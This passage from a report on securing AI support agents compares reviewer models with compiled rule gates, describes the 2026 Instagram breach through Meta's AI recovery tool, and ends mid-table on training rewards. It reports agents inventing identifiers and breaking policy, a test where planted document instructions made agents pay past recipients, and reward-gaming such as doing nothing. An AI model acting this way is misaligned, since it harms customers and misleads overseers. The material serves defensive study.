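The researchers attribute this to agents rarely recovering after a rejection. The abstract gives recovery rates from 21% down to near zero, but these figures are less reliable than they seem. The detailed results put recovery from policy rejections between 6% and 26%. The zeros come from a separate category, safety rejections on the shop tasks, and GPT-OSS-20B had only three of those.

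"Recovery" here means that the task succeeded after at least one rejection, so the recovery rate can't be much higher than the agent's usual success rate. Conversations with no rejection and no software error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with only a rejection. Rejections seem to have done fairly little harm to agents that failed about four tasks in five without them.

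The designs with a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. This increase is the "verifier tax" in the paper's title. Some of it comes from the planning step, because every design with a reviewer also had a planner.

The study's reviewer was another copy of the same small model, and an action went ahead by default after three rejections, so the study doesn't measure a hard gate. The default had little effect on the scores because it applied in only 28 of the 1,980 reviewed conversations. When the researchers recalculated the results as if the third rejection had ended the conversation, success fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. Even so, a shop would not want an address change or refund to go ahead after its reviewer had rejected it three times.

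In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and asked for a full refund. The agent had already looked up the reservation, which was more than 24 hours old, in basic economy and without insurance, but it still planned to give the refund. The reviewer correctly rejected the plan, and the agent then refused the refund even when the customer repeated the claim. Code that compared the booking time with the current time would have given the same answer without a second model.

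### Identifiers that the model made up

Many of the violations in *The Verifier Tax* involved customer or order identifiers the model had invented. In one shop conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but didn't want to share personal details in the chat. The agent, working without a reviewer, called the lookup tool with the name John Doe and the zip code 12345. The researchers report that the tool accepted these details, and the benchmark gave the conversation full marks.

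The paper puts the share of such violations at 93.7% for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, but describes this once as a share of all conversations and once as a share of unsafe outcomes. The count may also be too high because it covers any identifier that didn't come from the system's own data, which could include a correct order number that the customer typed.

A reviewer following this study's prompt would probably have let the John Doe call through, because the prompt requires it to approve every identity search. This may explain why so many conversations still contained a violation even though the reviewer caught nearly all the bad proposals it recognised.

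The researchers propose a "strict grounding gate" instead, but they haven't tested one. Ordinary code would keep a list of the identifiers that tools had returned during the conversation and refuse any call that used an identifier not on the list. If the agent made up a saved card for Dana's refund, the gate would block the call because no tool had returned that card.

Such a gate would have to handle lookups carefully, because they have to start from something the customer provides. To stop the John Doe call, it would also have to check that the customer had typed that name and zip code. A strict version would reject an order number that Dana read from her receipt until the agent had listed her orders and found the number among them.

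Grounding also doesn't authenticate anyone. If the impostor types Dana's name and postcode, the lookup returns her real customer ID, which then counts as grounded. When tools are bound to one account, the model doesn't control the customer ID, so a grounding gate is mainly useful for the other identifiers that the model still supplies.

### Rules compiled into code

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested fixed rules with much stronger models. They translated the airline and shop policies of τ²-bench into several dozen rules each. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which every check is guaranteed to finish with a definite answer. A refund rule for Dana's shop might look like this in a similar notation:

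```
Deny(call) :-
    Tool(call, "refund_order"),
    OrderIn(call, order),
    not WithinReturnPeriod(order).
```

The rule denies a refund unless the records show that the order is within the return period. It also denies the refund if the purchase date is missing, because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false.

Before a tool call runs, the gate checks the rules against facts from the call, earlier tool results and the customer's messages. If a rule denies the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

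Palumbo and colleagues report two measures of success. The first, pass^1, is the ordinary success rate. The second, **pass^k**, is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. The second matters for a service agent because hundreds of customers may bring the same problem, and an agent that usually gets it right will still fail some of them.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all the attempts:

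pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark then averages this over the tasks. Suppose an agent handles Dana's refund correctly in three of four attempts. Its pass^1 is 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, and its pass^4 is zero.

Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, four times each with the gate and four times each without it. The models had the written policy in both conditions.

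| Model and tasks | pass^1, without → with gate | pass^4, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2, airline | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, airline | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, shop | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, shop | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |

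The gate helped GPT-5.2 most on the airline tasks and seems to have hurt Gemini there. But each model's pass^4 also changed on the airline tasks where the gate never blocked it. Gemini's fell by 8.3 points on 48 of the 50 tasks, and GPT-5.2's rose by 12.9 points on the tasks where it was never blocked, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance.

The gate's effect is clearer on the tasks where it blocked something. Averaged over the models, pass^4 on those tasks rose from 6.1% to 51.5% for the airline and from 48.6% to 66.7% for the shop.

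These agents also recovered from refusals far better than the small models in *The Verifier Tax*. They completed 76.5% of the airline conversations and 82.4% of the shop conversations that had at least one blocked call. Much of that difference must come from the models, so it doesn't show that a refusal from code is easier to recover from than one from a reviewer. Training can also teach a model to recover after a refusal.

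The blocked calls show that good models still break ordinary rules. On the airline tasks, the gate stopped 42 calls over cancellation eligibility and 22 that would have added bags nobody had asked for. On the shop tasks, it stopped 24 refunds to a destination the policy didn't allow and 18 calls made before authentication. (The gate made the agent do the benchmark's weak identity check without making that check any stronger.)

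The typical check took less than a millisecond, and the average cost of a conversation rose by less than 4%. Most of the work is in writing several dozen correct rules for each policy.

### How much of a policy can become rules?

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tries to automate that work. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules. Ordinary code then repairs or rejects the faulty rules, and a vote across the five readings removes most of the unstable ones. The model, gemma-4-26B, is small enough for a company to run itself.

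They obtained candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. Checking, merging and voting left 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules. The gate may enforce a smaller share of the policy than the section counts suggest, because the compiler can extract a rule from a section and still miss other requirements in it.

The checking was essential. In the shop policy, the instruction to start by authenticating customers became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. In a separate trial with no checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

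Some rules pass these checks and are still wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when a company would want to request it. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A shop with saved transcripts can run the same test before switching on a new rule.

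The developer also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. A rule that forbids refunds on orders older than 30 days lets a refund through when the purchase date is missing. A rule that requires a purchase date within the last 30 days blocks it. The second wording is safer, although an honest customer whose date is missing will need somebody to find it.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate by running it on τ²-bench and checking every call that would change the database against a separate, hand-written set of rules.

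| Measure | Airline, without → with gate | Shop, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes that broke a rule | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Database changes made | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| Task success (pass^1) | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Success without a violation | 32.4% → 47.6% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

The shop results are probably more informative than the airline results, though the airline results look better. *Veritas* found that an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison on 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, made only 28 changes in 250 gated airline conversations, yet its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. Part of the airline gain may therefore come simply from stopping the agent. In the shop, the agent made almost as many changes as before and broke the rules much less often.

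Of the 40 remaining shop violations, 21 broke one of two requirements that the compiler had never turned into rules, which shows the danger of an incomplete set. One of these requirements limits where a refund can go, and it would matter most if someone tried to get Dana's money onto another card. Palumbo and colleagues did have a rule for this, and it blocked the 24 refunds.

A fixed rule can also be too broad. The airline policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the compiled rule blocked all changes to their flight bookings, including upgrades. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so their checker counted the upgrades as violations. Palumbo and colleagues' corresponding rule blocks a basic economy change only if the flights change.

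### Comparing the two kinds of gate directly

Yu and colleagues also built a model reviewer that read the whole conversation before each change to the database, and tested it on the same airline tasks. Its pass^1 was 47.2%, against 47.6% for the fixed gate, and its pass^5 was 38%, against 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant. So a model reviewer can achieve about the same task success as compiled rules, at least when the rules cover only part of the policy.

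The reviewer made the average conversation 74% longer and required 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. Its quality also depended heavily on which model it used, and pass^5 fell to 16% with a locally run one.

A stronger argument for code comes from a check of 160 database changes, a sample that deliberately included extra violations. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, to judge each change and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-coded rules. The verdicts differed in 77 cases. In 30 of those, the transcript showed that the model had misstated a recorded fact or made a calculation error using one. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The code was wrong in 3 cases.

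Nearly all the other disagreements were about interpreting the confirmation rule. A shop can therefore use code to check purchase dates and fare classes, and a model reviewer as a second check on the parts of the policy that nobody has managed to turn into code. As with identity, the reviewer should be able to refuse a call that the code allows, but not to approve one that the code refuses.

### Consent has to cover the particular action

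Consent is harder to check than a purchase date, because software has to recognise that Dana agreed and work out what she agreed to. Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. A customer's "yes" to changing one booking could therefore also count as consent to cancel another. Their shop rules are stricter and accept an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the call and concerned the same order.

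In Yu and colleagues' gate, each confirmation covers one attempt at one change, so a second change or a retry after a failed call needs another "yes". This prevents one answer from covering a series of actions, but it can be tiresome. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals on the airline tasks and 84% on the shop tasks.

Some of the gate's apparent benefit also depends on this strict reading. If one "yes" may cover all the changes the agent has just announced, the shop's gain in violation-free success falls from 6.8 points to 0.7.

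The shop can ask fewer of these questions by letting Dana approve a list of exact calls, as Kodathala and colleagues propose for a single call. She would see the new address for one lamp and the refund for the other, then approve both with one button. If either change is risky, the button would be on her registered device. If both are minor, a button in her logged-in chat is probably enough, and it is still easier to interpret than a hesitant yes that also asks about the other lamp.

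A general request for help isn't consent to every action the agent then takes. In a separate banking test, Yu and colleagues planted instructions in documents the agent had to read. Their gate counted a payment as requested if its recipient already appeared in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attacked conversations, the planted text led the agent to pay a past recipient, so the gate allowed the payment.

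### When no record can confirm the story

Suppose Dana asks for her refund on day 40 and says she missed the deadline because her father died. Code can establish that she is ten days late, but not whether her reason is true.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, similarly distinguish following a rule from doing what the user wanted. They argue that the first has a yes-or-no answer, while the second can only be estimated, because nobody can look inside the user's mind to check. They object to systems that call both "verified". A bereavement leaves more evidence than an intention, but the shop would make the same mistake if it recorded "bereavement verified" because the model found Dana convincing.

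Code can still check some facts when it cannot verify the caller's story. Under Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules, a passenger with insurance may cancel for health or weather reasons. The gate can confirm that the reservation includes insurance and that the passenger gave one of those reasons, but not that she is ill. It can also stop the agent from supplying the reason itself. On the shop tasks, it blocked 11 cancellation calls whose reason the customer had neither stated nor confirmed.

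Fixed rules also help when customers keep changing their story. In one type of airline task, the customer first says he booked by accident, then says his plans changed. Neither reason alone qualifies him to cancel, so changing his reason doesn't help. He can still cancel if the reservation qualifies in another way, for example if he booked it within the last 24 hours.

For a real exception, the shop should normally let a staff member decide. The model can ask Dana what happened, explain what evidence the shop accepts and pass on a summary so she doesn't have to repeat herself. The refund tool stays locked until the staff member's approval is recorded.

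The shop may reasonably let the model decide small cases. It could allow one goodwill refund of up to £20 per account each year, with code enforcing the amount and the frequency. Some people will lie about a bereavement to get the refund, but each account can cost the shop at most £20 a year. The shop may also prefer this to asking a grieving customer for a death certificate over a small purchase.

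A correct refusal can still leave the customer in trouble. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user's agent pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands far more personal data than it should. A security gate rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the deposit was worth the loss of privacy. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but the problem applies equally to a shop that refuses Dana on day 40 and closes the chat.

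They suggest deciding how to undo an action before allowing it, and attaching that remedy to the permission. They also suspect that easy remedies could tempt developers to neglect the checks that come first. A shop can start more simply, with software that responds when the gate blocks a request that staff might grant. It should open a case, pause any deadline and tell Dana when to expect an answer.

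The staff member should also see how the caller authenticated. A death in the family is a good reason to extend a return period, but an impostor could invent one to get the refund sent to a new card. Staff can waive the deadline out of sympathy and still require the passkey.

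## Account recovery and callers who cannot log in

Requiring a passkey doesn't help if Dana kept it on a phone she has just lost. She then has to prove who she is some other way. Her former flatmate can't log in to her account either, and he can tell the agent the same story about a lost phone.

Account recovery lets a customer back in after she loses a password, a device or a phone number. If recovery accepts weaker evidence than the login, an impostor will use it to get around even a strong passkey. In the spring of 2026, attackers got into Instagram accounts this way, through an AI support tool that Meta had built for locked-out users.

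### The Instagram breach

Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI assistant that could help people recover their accounts. In March 2026 it began offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, is the most detailed official account of what went wrong. A user locked out of Instagram could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have checked that the email address they gave belonged to the account and rejected the request if it didn't. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to whatever address the person gave. Whoever received the link could choose a new password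 and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. That total is an upper bound because some of those people may have been the real owners recovering their own accounts. Meta says it counted users who had their password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta's letter gives this explanation for the 37 users in Nebraska, and SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports the same caveat for the national total.

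The figure is an upper bound only for that group. It leaves out anyone with two-factor authentication if a stranger reset their password but couldn't log in. It also counts Instagram users, and Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned them that the intruder might have reached their connected Facebook and Threads accounts too. Meta doesn't know what the intruders read, but they could have seen private messages, birth dates and contact details.

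Two-factor authentication helped because the attackers had replaced only the password and didn't have the second factor that Instagram's login still required. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers who published a video of the method said it had failed against every account with a second factor. Even a texted code, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. A shop can get the same protection by ensuring that resetting one factor never removes or replaces the other.

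On the day it discovered the problem, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the reset links the path had produced. It also put the affected accounts behind a mandatory security check. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool, and said it was reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. A week later, Meta told users it had fixed the bug.

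It is harder to tell whether the tool has returned. In September 2026, Meta's *Customer support* page still offered help to some logged-out users in the US and Canada, but its wording was nearly the same as the March announcement's. The page didn't mention High Touch Support or a relaunch.

### Where the early reports and Meta disagree

The first news reports relied heavily on security researchers and on messages from the Telegram channels where the attackers traded advice. Two of these reports, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot to* and Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026), differ from Meta's later notices on points that matter to a designer. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, the newsletter article that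 first reported the Maine filing, differs from the notices on the number of accounts hacked.

| Question | Press reports | Meta's notices |
|---|---|---|
| Did two-factor authentication protect accounts? | No, according to The Decoder and Engadget; yes, according to the hackers whom Krebs on Security cited | Yes |
| When did the attacks begin? | Telegram users were discussing the method in March | 17 April |
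| When did Meta act? | 29 May, according to The Decoder | 31 May |
| How many accounts? | "At least" 20,225, according to this week in security | At most 20,225 |

Meta is probably right that two-factor authentication protected accounts, because even the hackers, who had good reason to exaggerate what their method could do, said that a second factor stopped it. If the early reports were right instead, Meta's total would be too low, because it excludes every account with a second factor.

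The two starting dates may both be correct, since people could have discussed the method for weeks before the first takeover that Meta traced. The dates given for when Meta acted are harder to reconcile, but an emergency fix on the Friday may have stopped only part of the problem. The phrase "at least" most likely comes from a misreading of Meta's count.

### Did someone talk the chatbot into it?

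Much of the press reported that hackers had tricked Meta's AI support chatbot. In the video that Krebs on Security described, an attacker asked the chatbot to link an Instagram account to a new email address. The chatbot sent a code to that address, and the code allowed a password reset. But a Meta spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support* said that internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

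Both accounts may be accurate, because the video shows the chat while Meta is describing the software behind it. The attacker asked for a link, the assistant passed on the request, and the software that should have refused it sent the link. Clubic's *Plus de 20 000 comptes Instagram compromis* (2026) similarly attributes the compromised accounts to a fault in the recovery process and not only to an overly obliging chatbot.

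Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, because it had advertised the assistant as good for security. In March it claimed that its AI could recognise a takeover from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, according to a 404 Media report excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety allegedly linked to*. But the attackers seem to have barely had to persuade the assistant, which fits Meta's explanation.

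Even if the press is right that the model should have refused, most of the requests would have given it little reason to. A more careful model might have picked out as suspicious the request to link the Obama White House account, which the attackers did take over, to an unfamiliar address. But an honest person who is locked out would also type "I've lost my old email, please use this one", and the tool existed to help that person.

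The attackers made a routine request about accounts that weren't theirs. They apparently didn't have to change the model's behaviour, so The Decoder's term for the attack, "prompt injection", doesn't fit very well. If a better model had turned away nine out of ten attackers, and none had tried again, about 2,000 accounts could still have been taken over.

The model's other clues were weak too. The attackers used VPNs to make their connections appear to come from near the account owner's home. Engadget infers that the assistant relied on location, and Meta had said its systems were getting better at recognising familiar devices and places. The Decoder, citing a security blog, reports that some attackers passed an automated selfie check with video generated from the victim's public photos. Meta's notices don't confirm this, but a shop should still be wary of checking a face against photos that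 anyone can copy.

If Meta is right, the breach shows that a deterministic check protects only the paths that go through it, which is the old argument for complete mediation. Meta presumably had the email check elsewhere, since it describes the fault as lying in a separate path. An auditor who tested the ordinary password reset page might have found that the check worked every time and assumed that the assistant used it too.

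Adding a service agent makes it easier to send a reset by mistake to an address that isn't on the account. A shop's reset page may offer only the contacts already on the account, so the function behind it never needed to check the address. If a developer then lets the agent call that function directly with an address from the chat, nothing checks that the address belongs to the account.

### Taking the address away from the model

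The shop can avoid this by changing the tool that sends the link. A risky version takes an address from the conversation:

```
send_reset(account, email):                  # the model fills in both
    send_link(email, account)
```

A safer version lets the model choose only the kind of contact:

```
send_reset(account, channel):                # channel is "email" or "phone"
    contact = registered_contact(account, channel, minimum_age = 30 days)
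    if contact exists and limits allow:      send_link(contact, account)
    return "If we have a suitable contact on file, we have sent a link"
```

The model still names the account, because nobody has logged in and the session has no account to supply. This is acceptable because naming Dana's account only makes the shop send her a message. Like the verification tool, this one gives the same answer whether or not the account exists. The limits stop a stranger from flooding Dana's inbox.

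Every route to a password reset, including the website, the agent and the support staff's screen, should call this one function. If each route had its own copy, somebody could forget the check in one of them.

The shop should also count the reset links it sends to addresses that weren't already on the account. There should be none, so even one should set off an alarm. The Instagram breach affected at most about 450 accounts a day, on average, for more than six weeks.

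### A recovery procedure

Suppose Dana has lost her phone, and her passkey with it. The shop can handle her request like this:

1. The agent asks what she can still use. She may have a laptop that is signed in, a recovery code that she printed when she opened the account, or the email address that she registered. A model is good at this part, because people who are locked out often don't know which of these would help.
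2. The software sends a code only to a contact that was on the account before the trouble began. The model can neither supply an address nor see the code.
3. The recovery system replaces only what Dana has lost. A code from her email may let her reset a password, but it shouldn't be enough to remove her second factor as well.
4. The software notifies every other contact on the account, including any that she wants to replace. The message describes the change and includes a button to stop it.
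5. If she can't use any registered contact, or wants to add a new one on weak evidence, the change waits for a few days.
6. For a short time after the recovery, the shop blocks refunds to new cards and further changes to her contact details.
7. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, a trained member of staff takes over. The account tools stay locked in the meantime.

The Instagram attackers would have failed at the second step. The Decoder similarly reports that the missing safeguard was a message to the original email address or a notification to an already verified device.

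The 30-day minimum age in the example tool deals with an account that somebody has already taken over. If the flatmate got in last week and replaced Dana's email with his own, a code sent to the current address would go to him. The shop should keep old contacts for a while after a change so that it can still reach her. It also shouldn't let one button settle the matter, because the flatmate could press it to stop Dana from recovering her account. When two contacts disagree, the software should freeze risky changes and send the case to staff.

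A printed recovery code is probably the easiest improvement, since Dana could use it without her phone. She would have to keep it somewhere other than the flat she just left.

### How long should the change wait?

A delay stops an impostor only if the real owner sees the notice before the delay ends. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 recovery requests backed by weak evidence, and 10 come from impostors. Suppose that on each day of the delay, an owner who hasn't yet seen the notice has a 50% chance of seeing it and stopping the change. The chance that an impostor's request still goes through after a delay of *t* days is 0.5ᵗ.

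| Delay | Takeovers stopped, on average | Total waiting by honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.0 of 10 | 990 days |
| 3 days | 8.8 of 10 | 2,970 days |
| 7 days | 9.9 of 10 | 6,930 days |

With a three-day delay, honest customers wait about 340 days in total for each takeover stopped. Extending the delay to seven days stops only about one more takeover and adds nearly 4,000 days of waiting. The figures are invented, but each extra day of delay will generally add less protection than the last if most owners who react do so quickly. This is a good reason to keep the delay short and impose it only on callers with weak evidence of their identity. Dana shouldn't have to wait at all if she can still open her registered email and only needs a new password.

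A delay doesn't help if nobody reads the notices. According to Engadget, the Obama White House account hadn't posted since 2017 when the attackers used it. If an account has been quiet for years, the shop should ask for stronger evidence instead of waiting longer.

A shop should require stronger proof before restoring access to valuable accounts, perhaps those with a large gift-card balance or several saved cards. Attackers can put a lot of effort into taking over such accounts. The people behind the Instagram video claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. For its valuable accounts, the shop could require two separate pieces of evidence, such as a recovery code and a code sent to a registered phone, along with approval from a member of staff. The software should choose which accounts need this, and the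 agent shouldn't reveal that an account is on the list.

### What strict recovery costs honest people

Every step that stops the flatmate can also stop Dana. If she changed her phone number and email address when she moved and forgot to tell the shop, none of her registered contacts will work, and she will look much like an impostor who has done some research.

Meta's assistant addressed a real problem. The security blog that Krebs on Security quotes says that recovering a locked Instagram account, especially a valuable one, can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed that September, alleges that Meta does nothing for people who lose their accounts to hackers, and blames the company for cutting its support team in late 2022 and early 2023. These allegations predate the breach by more than a year and a half, but they help explain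 why a company would want recovery to be fast.

Meta reported in December 2025 that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in relative terms in the US and Canada that year. It didn't give the starting rate, and a 30% relative rise could be from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. It also didn't report how many recoveries had gone to the wrong person. A system that approves more recovery requests will help more honest people even if it also helps more thieves, so a shop needs to measure both correct and wrongful recoveries.

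Some people never reach a person who could help them. *Meta a supprimé tous ses comptes Facebook et Instagram du jour au* (2026) retells a CBC report about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who lost nearly 20 years of photos and memories when Meta removed her three accounts for breaking its rules. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and every support route she tried led to a chatbot. She then paid for a subscription, hoping to reach a human, but got another chatbot, which told her she had used up her support requests. Meta had banned her, so better authentication wouldn't have saved her accounts. But a recovery procedure that ends with "pass the rest to trained staff" would fail Dana in the same way if there were no such staff.

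The harm from a false rejection depends on what the account holds. Ault lost photos, memories and professional contacts. Dana may lose only her order history, and she can open a new account in two minutes.

A shop can often solve the immediate problem without letting the caller into the account. If Dana is worried about order 4471, staff could pause the parcel for a day or two while they look into it. They could also cancel the order, refund the original card and let her buy the lamp again from a new account. An impostor who made either request would get neither the lamp nor the money, but he could still disrupt her order. The shop should therefore notify Dana and limit how often anyone can make these requests.

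### Do human support staff do any better?

Handing difficult cases to people makes sense only if they judge those cases better than the model does. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate support employees into giving them access to someone else's account, and that AI bots are equally eager to help and open to trickery. He gave no figures, so his observation doesn't show whether staff or models let in more impostors.

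In the Instagram case, staff might not have helped much. If they had used the same faulty path, the system would have accepted any address they typed, so an employee who believed the caller would have sent the reset link to the same stranger.

People are slower, though, which gives some protection. If an employee had spent 15 minutes on each of 20,225 requests, they would have taken about 5,000 hours, and a queue that long would have drawn attention well before the end. Meta advertised an assistant that could respond in under five seconds, and it was presumably as quick for the attackers. The same queue would also have kept honest people waiting.

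Staff can also gather evidence that the agent can't. They might ask Dana to bring an identity document to a branch or show a bank statement with the payment for the lamp. They can ring the old number and speak to whoever answers. For a valuable account, a second employee who hasn't heard the caller's story can approve the change, so the caller is less able to win approval by sounding sympathetic.

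The recovery process doesn't work if an employee can skip it for a caller who sounds upset. The shop should give staff a recovery tool that records the evidence they saw and blocks recovery without it. The agent's summary doesn't count as evidence of identity, just as it doesn't in a handoff between two agents.

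## What to train the model to do when identity is settled outside it

Locking tools until the caller is verified keeps strangers out of an account, but it doesn't ensure that the model completes the caller's request, such as sending an order to a new address. In VAmoS Energy, where software decided who was verified, Meyer and colleagues counted only 29.1% of calls as complete. The best of the fourteen systems completed 44.7%. Success fell from 56.3% for callers with two requests to 23.8% for callers with four, though the tasks also differed. Models still need a lot of training in this setting, but very little of it involves judging who the caller is.

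### What is still the model's job

| Behaviour | What the training software can record |
|---|---|
| Ask for the right details when a request needs them, and not before | Demands for details during general questions; verification calls with a detail missing |
| Call the verification tool instead of judging the answers | Account tools called before verification succeeds; replies that call someone verified when the session record doesn't |
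| Invent no identifiers or account facts | Values in a tool call that neither the caller nor a tool supplied; amounts in a reply that match no tool result |
| Give no hints after a failed check | Replies that name a detail as wrong or suggest a correction |
| Explain a refusal and find a permitted next step | Whether an honest caller still gets what the rules allow |
| Notice signs that someone else is using an open session | Requests for fresh proof, both in scripted cases that need it and in cases that don't |
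| Hand over when no rule decides | Transfers to staff, both needed and needless |

Code can check most of the tool calls exactly. The replies are harder to check, and a shop will probably need a language model to grade some of them.

Even when the verification tool doesn't reveal which detail was wrong, the model can make up a hint. If it tells Dana that her postcode is wrong when she actually misremembered her last bill, she may change the correct postcode and waste another attempt.

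An open session is the hardest case. If Dana's former flatmate uses the tablet she left signed in, asks what is in order 4471, and then asks to have it sent to his address, the model can't prove that he isn't Dana. But it can ask the login system to verify the user again, which takes the real Dana a minute if the suspicion is wrong.

### Learning from simulated dialogues

A shop can put these behaviours in the model's instructions, and it should. Reinforcement learning goes further by letting the model practise and rewarding the conversations that go well. For a service agent it works roughly like this:

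1. The training software makes a fresh copy of the shop's database and attaches the tools.
2. A simulated caller opens the conversation. Its script contains its real identity, its request and the details it knows. The agent can't see the script.
3. The agent talks and calls tools until the conversation ends.
4. Code compares the final database with the one that a correct conversation would leave, and counts the recorded violations.
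5. The software repeats the case several times, then adjusts the model to make the better-scoring conversations more likely.

The scripts can contain conditions. In one of the bank tasks that Shi and colleagues wrote, the caller reports finding a card in a jacket pocket, but only after the agent has frozen all three cards. A shop could script a caller who looks for an old bill after the first check fails. For impostors, it could borrow from the manipulative customers that Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) used to test τ-bench agents in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*.

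Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes the reward for a conversation as

r = u − λv

where *u* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, *v* is the number of tool calls that a gate would refuse, and λ is the price of each.

The second term is necessary because an agent can break the rules and still leave the database in the correct final state. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips a bank's authentication steps. Li and Shi trained small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on system-administration and customer-service exercises with rules such as verifying a precondition before acting. Models rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every attempt. Penalizing each action that broke a rule brought violations close to zero, and success stayed high.

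The penalty for breaking rules doesn't work on its own. When Li and Shi removed the reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. They also reward the agent for meeting a precondition. A shop that copies this should reward a successful verification only once, or the model may learn to verify the same caller repeatedly.

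Training can also fail to credit individual steps. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes how the result of the whole conversation can outweigh a small reward for a useful lookup. A model could then learn to avoid a good verification call because the conversation later failed for another reason. Li and Shi scale the two signals separately so that neither overwhelms the other.

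All this depends on the simulated callers following their scripts. Meyer and colleagues had to discard 305 of their 4,200 calls because the caller skipped a request, supplied a figure it should have asked for, or hung up early. An impostor that accidentally gives the right details would teach the model the wrong lesson, so the impostor's script shouldn't contain those details.

Even a well-behaved simulator may not act like real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people and measured how differently the two groups behaved. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human users.

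### Three callers with the same first words

Suppose three simulated callers all begin with "Hi, it's Dana. Can you send order 4471 to my new address?" The honest caller knows her details. The forgetful one is also Dana, but she gets a detail wrong and corrects it on her second try. The impostor never gets them right.

In this example, there is no gate yet, so a premature address change goes through. The correct final database has the new address for the first two callers and the old address for the impostor. The table gives the reward for the outcome, and any second number is that reward minus 1 for an unverified change.

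| What the model does | Honest | Forgetful | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the address at once | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then −1 |
| Refuses at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Verifies, but gives up after one failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verifies, and allows another try | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The behavior in the last row is clearly the best, but a model in training can't do it reliably yet. Suppose that when the model verifies first, 80% of account holders pass, those who fail are mostly forgetful, and impostors still talk it into the change 10% of the time. The model can't tell from a caller's opening words whether they are the account holder or an impostor, so its best first move depends on who usually calls.

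If *p* is the share of callers who are impostors and the reward depends only on the outcome, changing the address immediately gives an average reward of 1 − *p*, refusing immediately gives *p*, and verifying first gives 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*.

| Impostors in training | Changes at once | Verifies first | Refuses at once |
|---|---|---|---|
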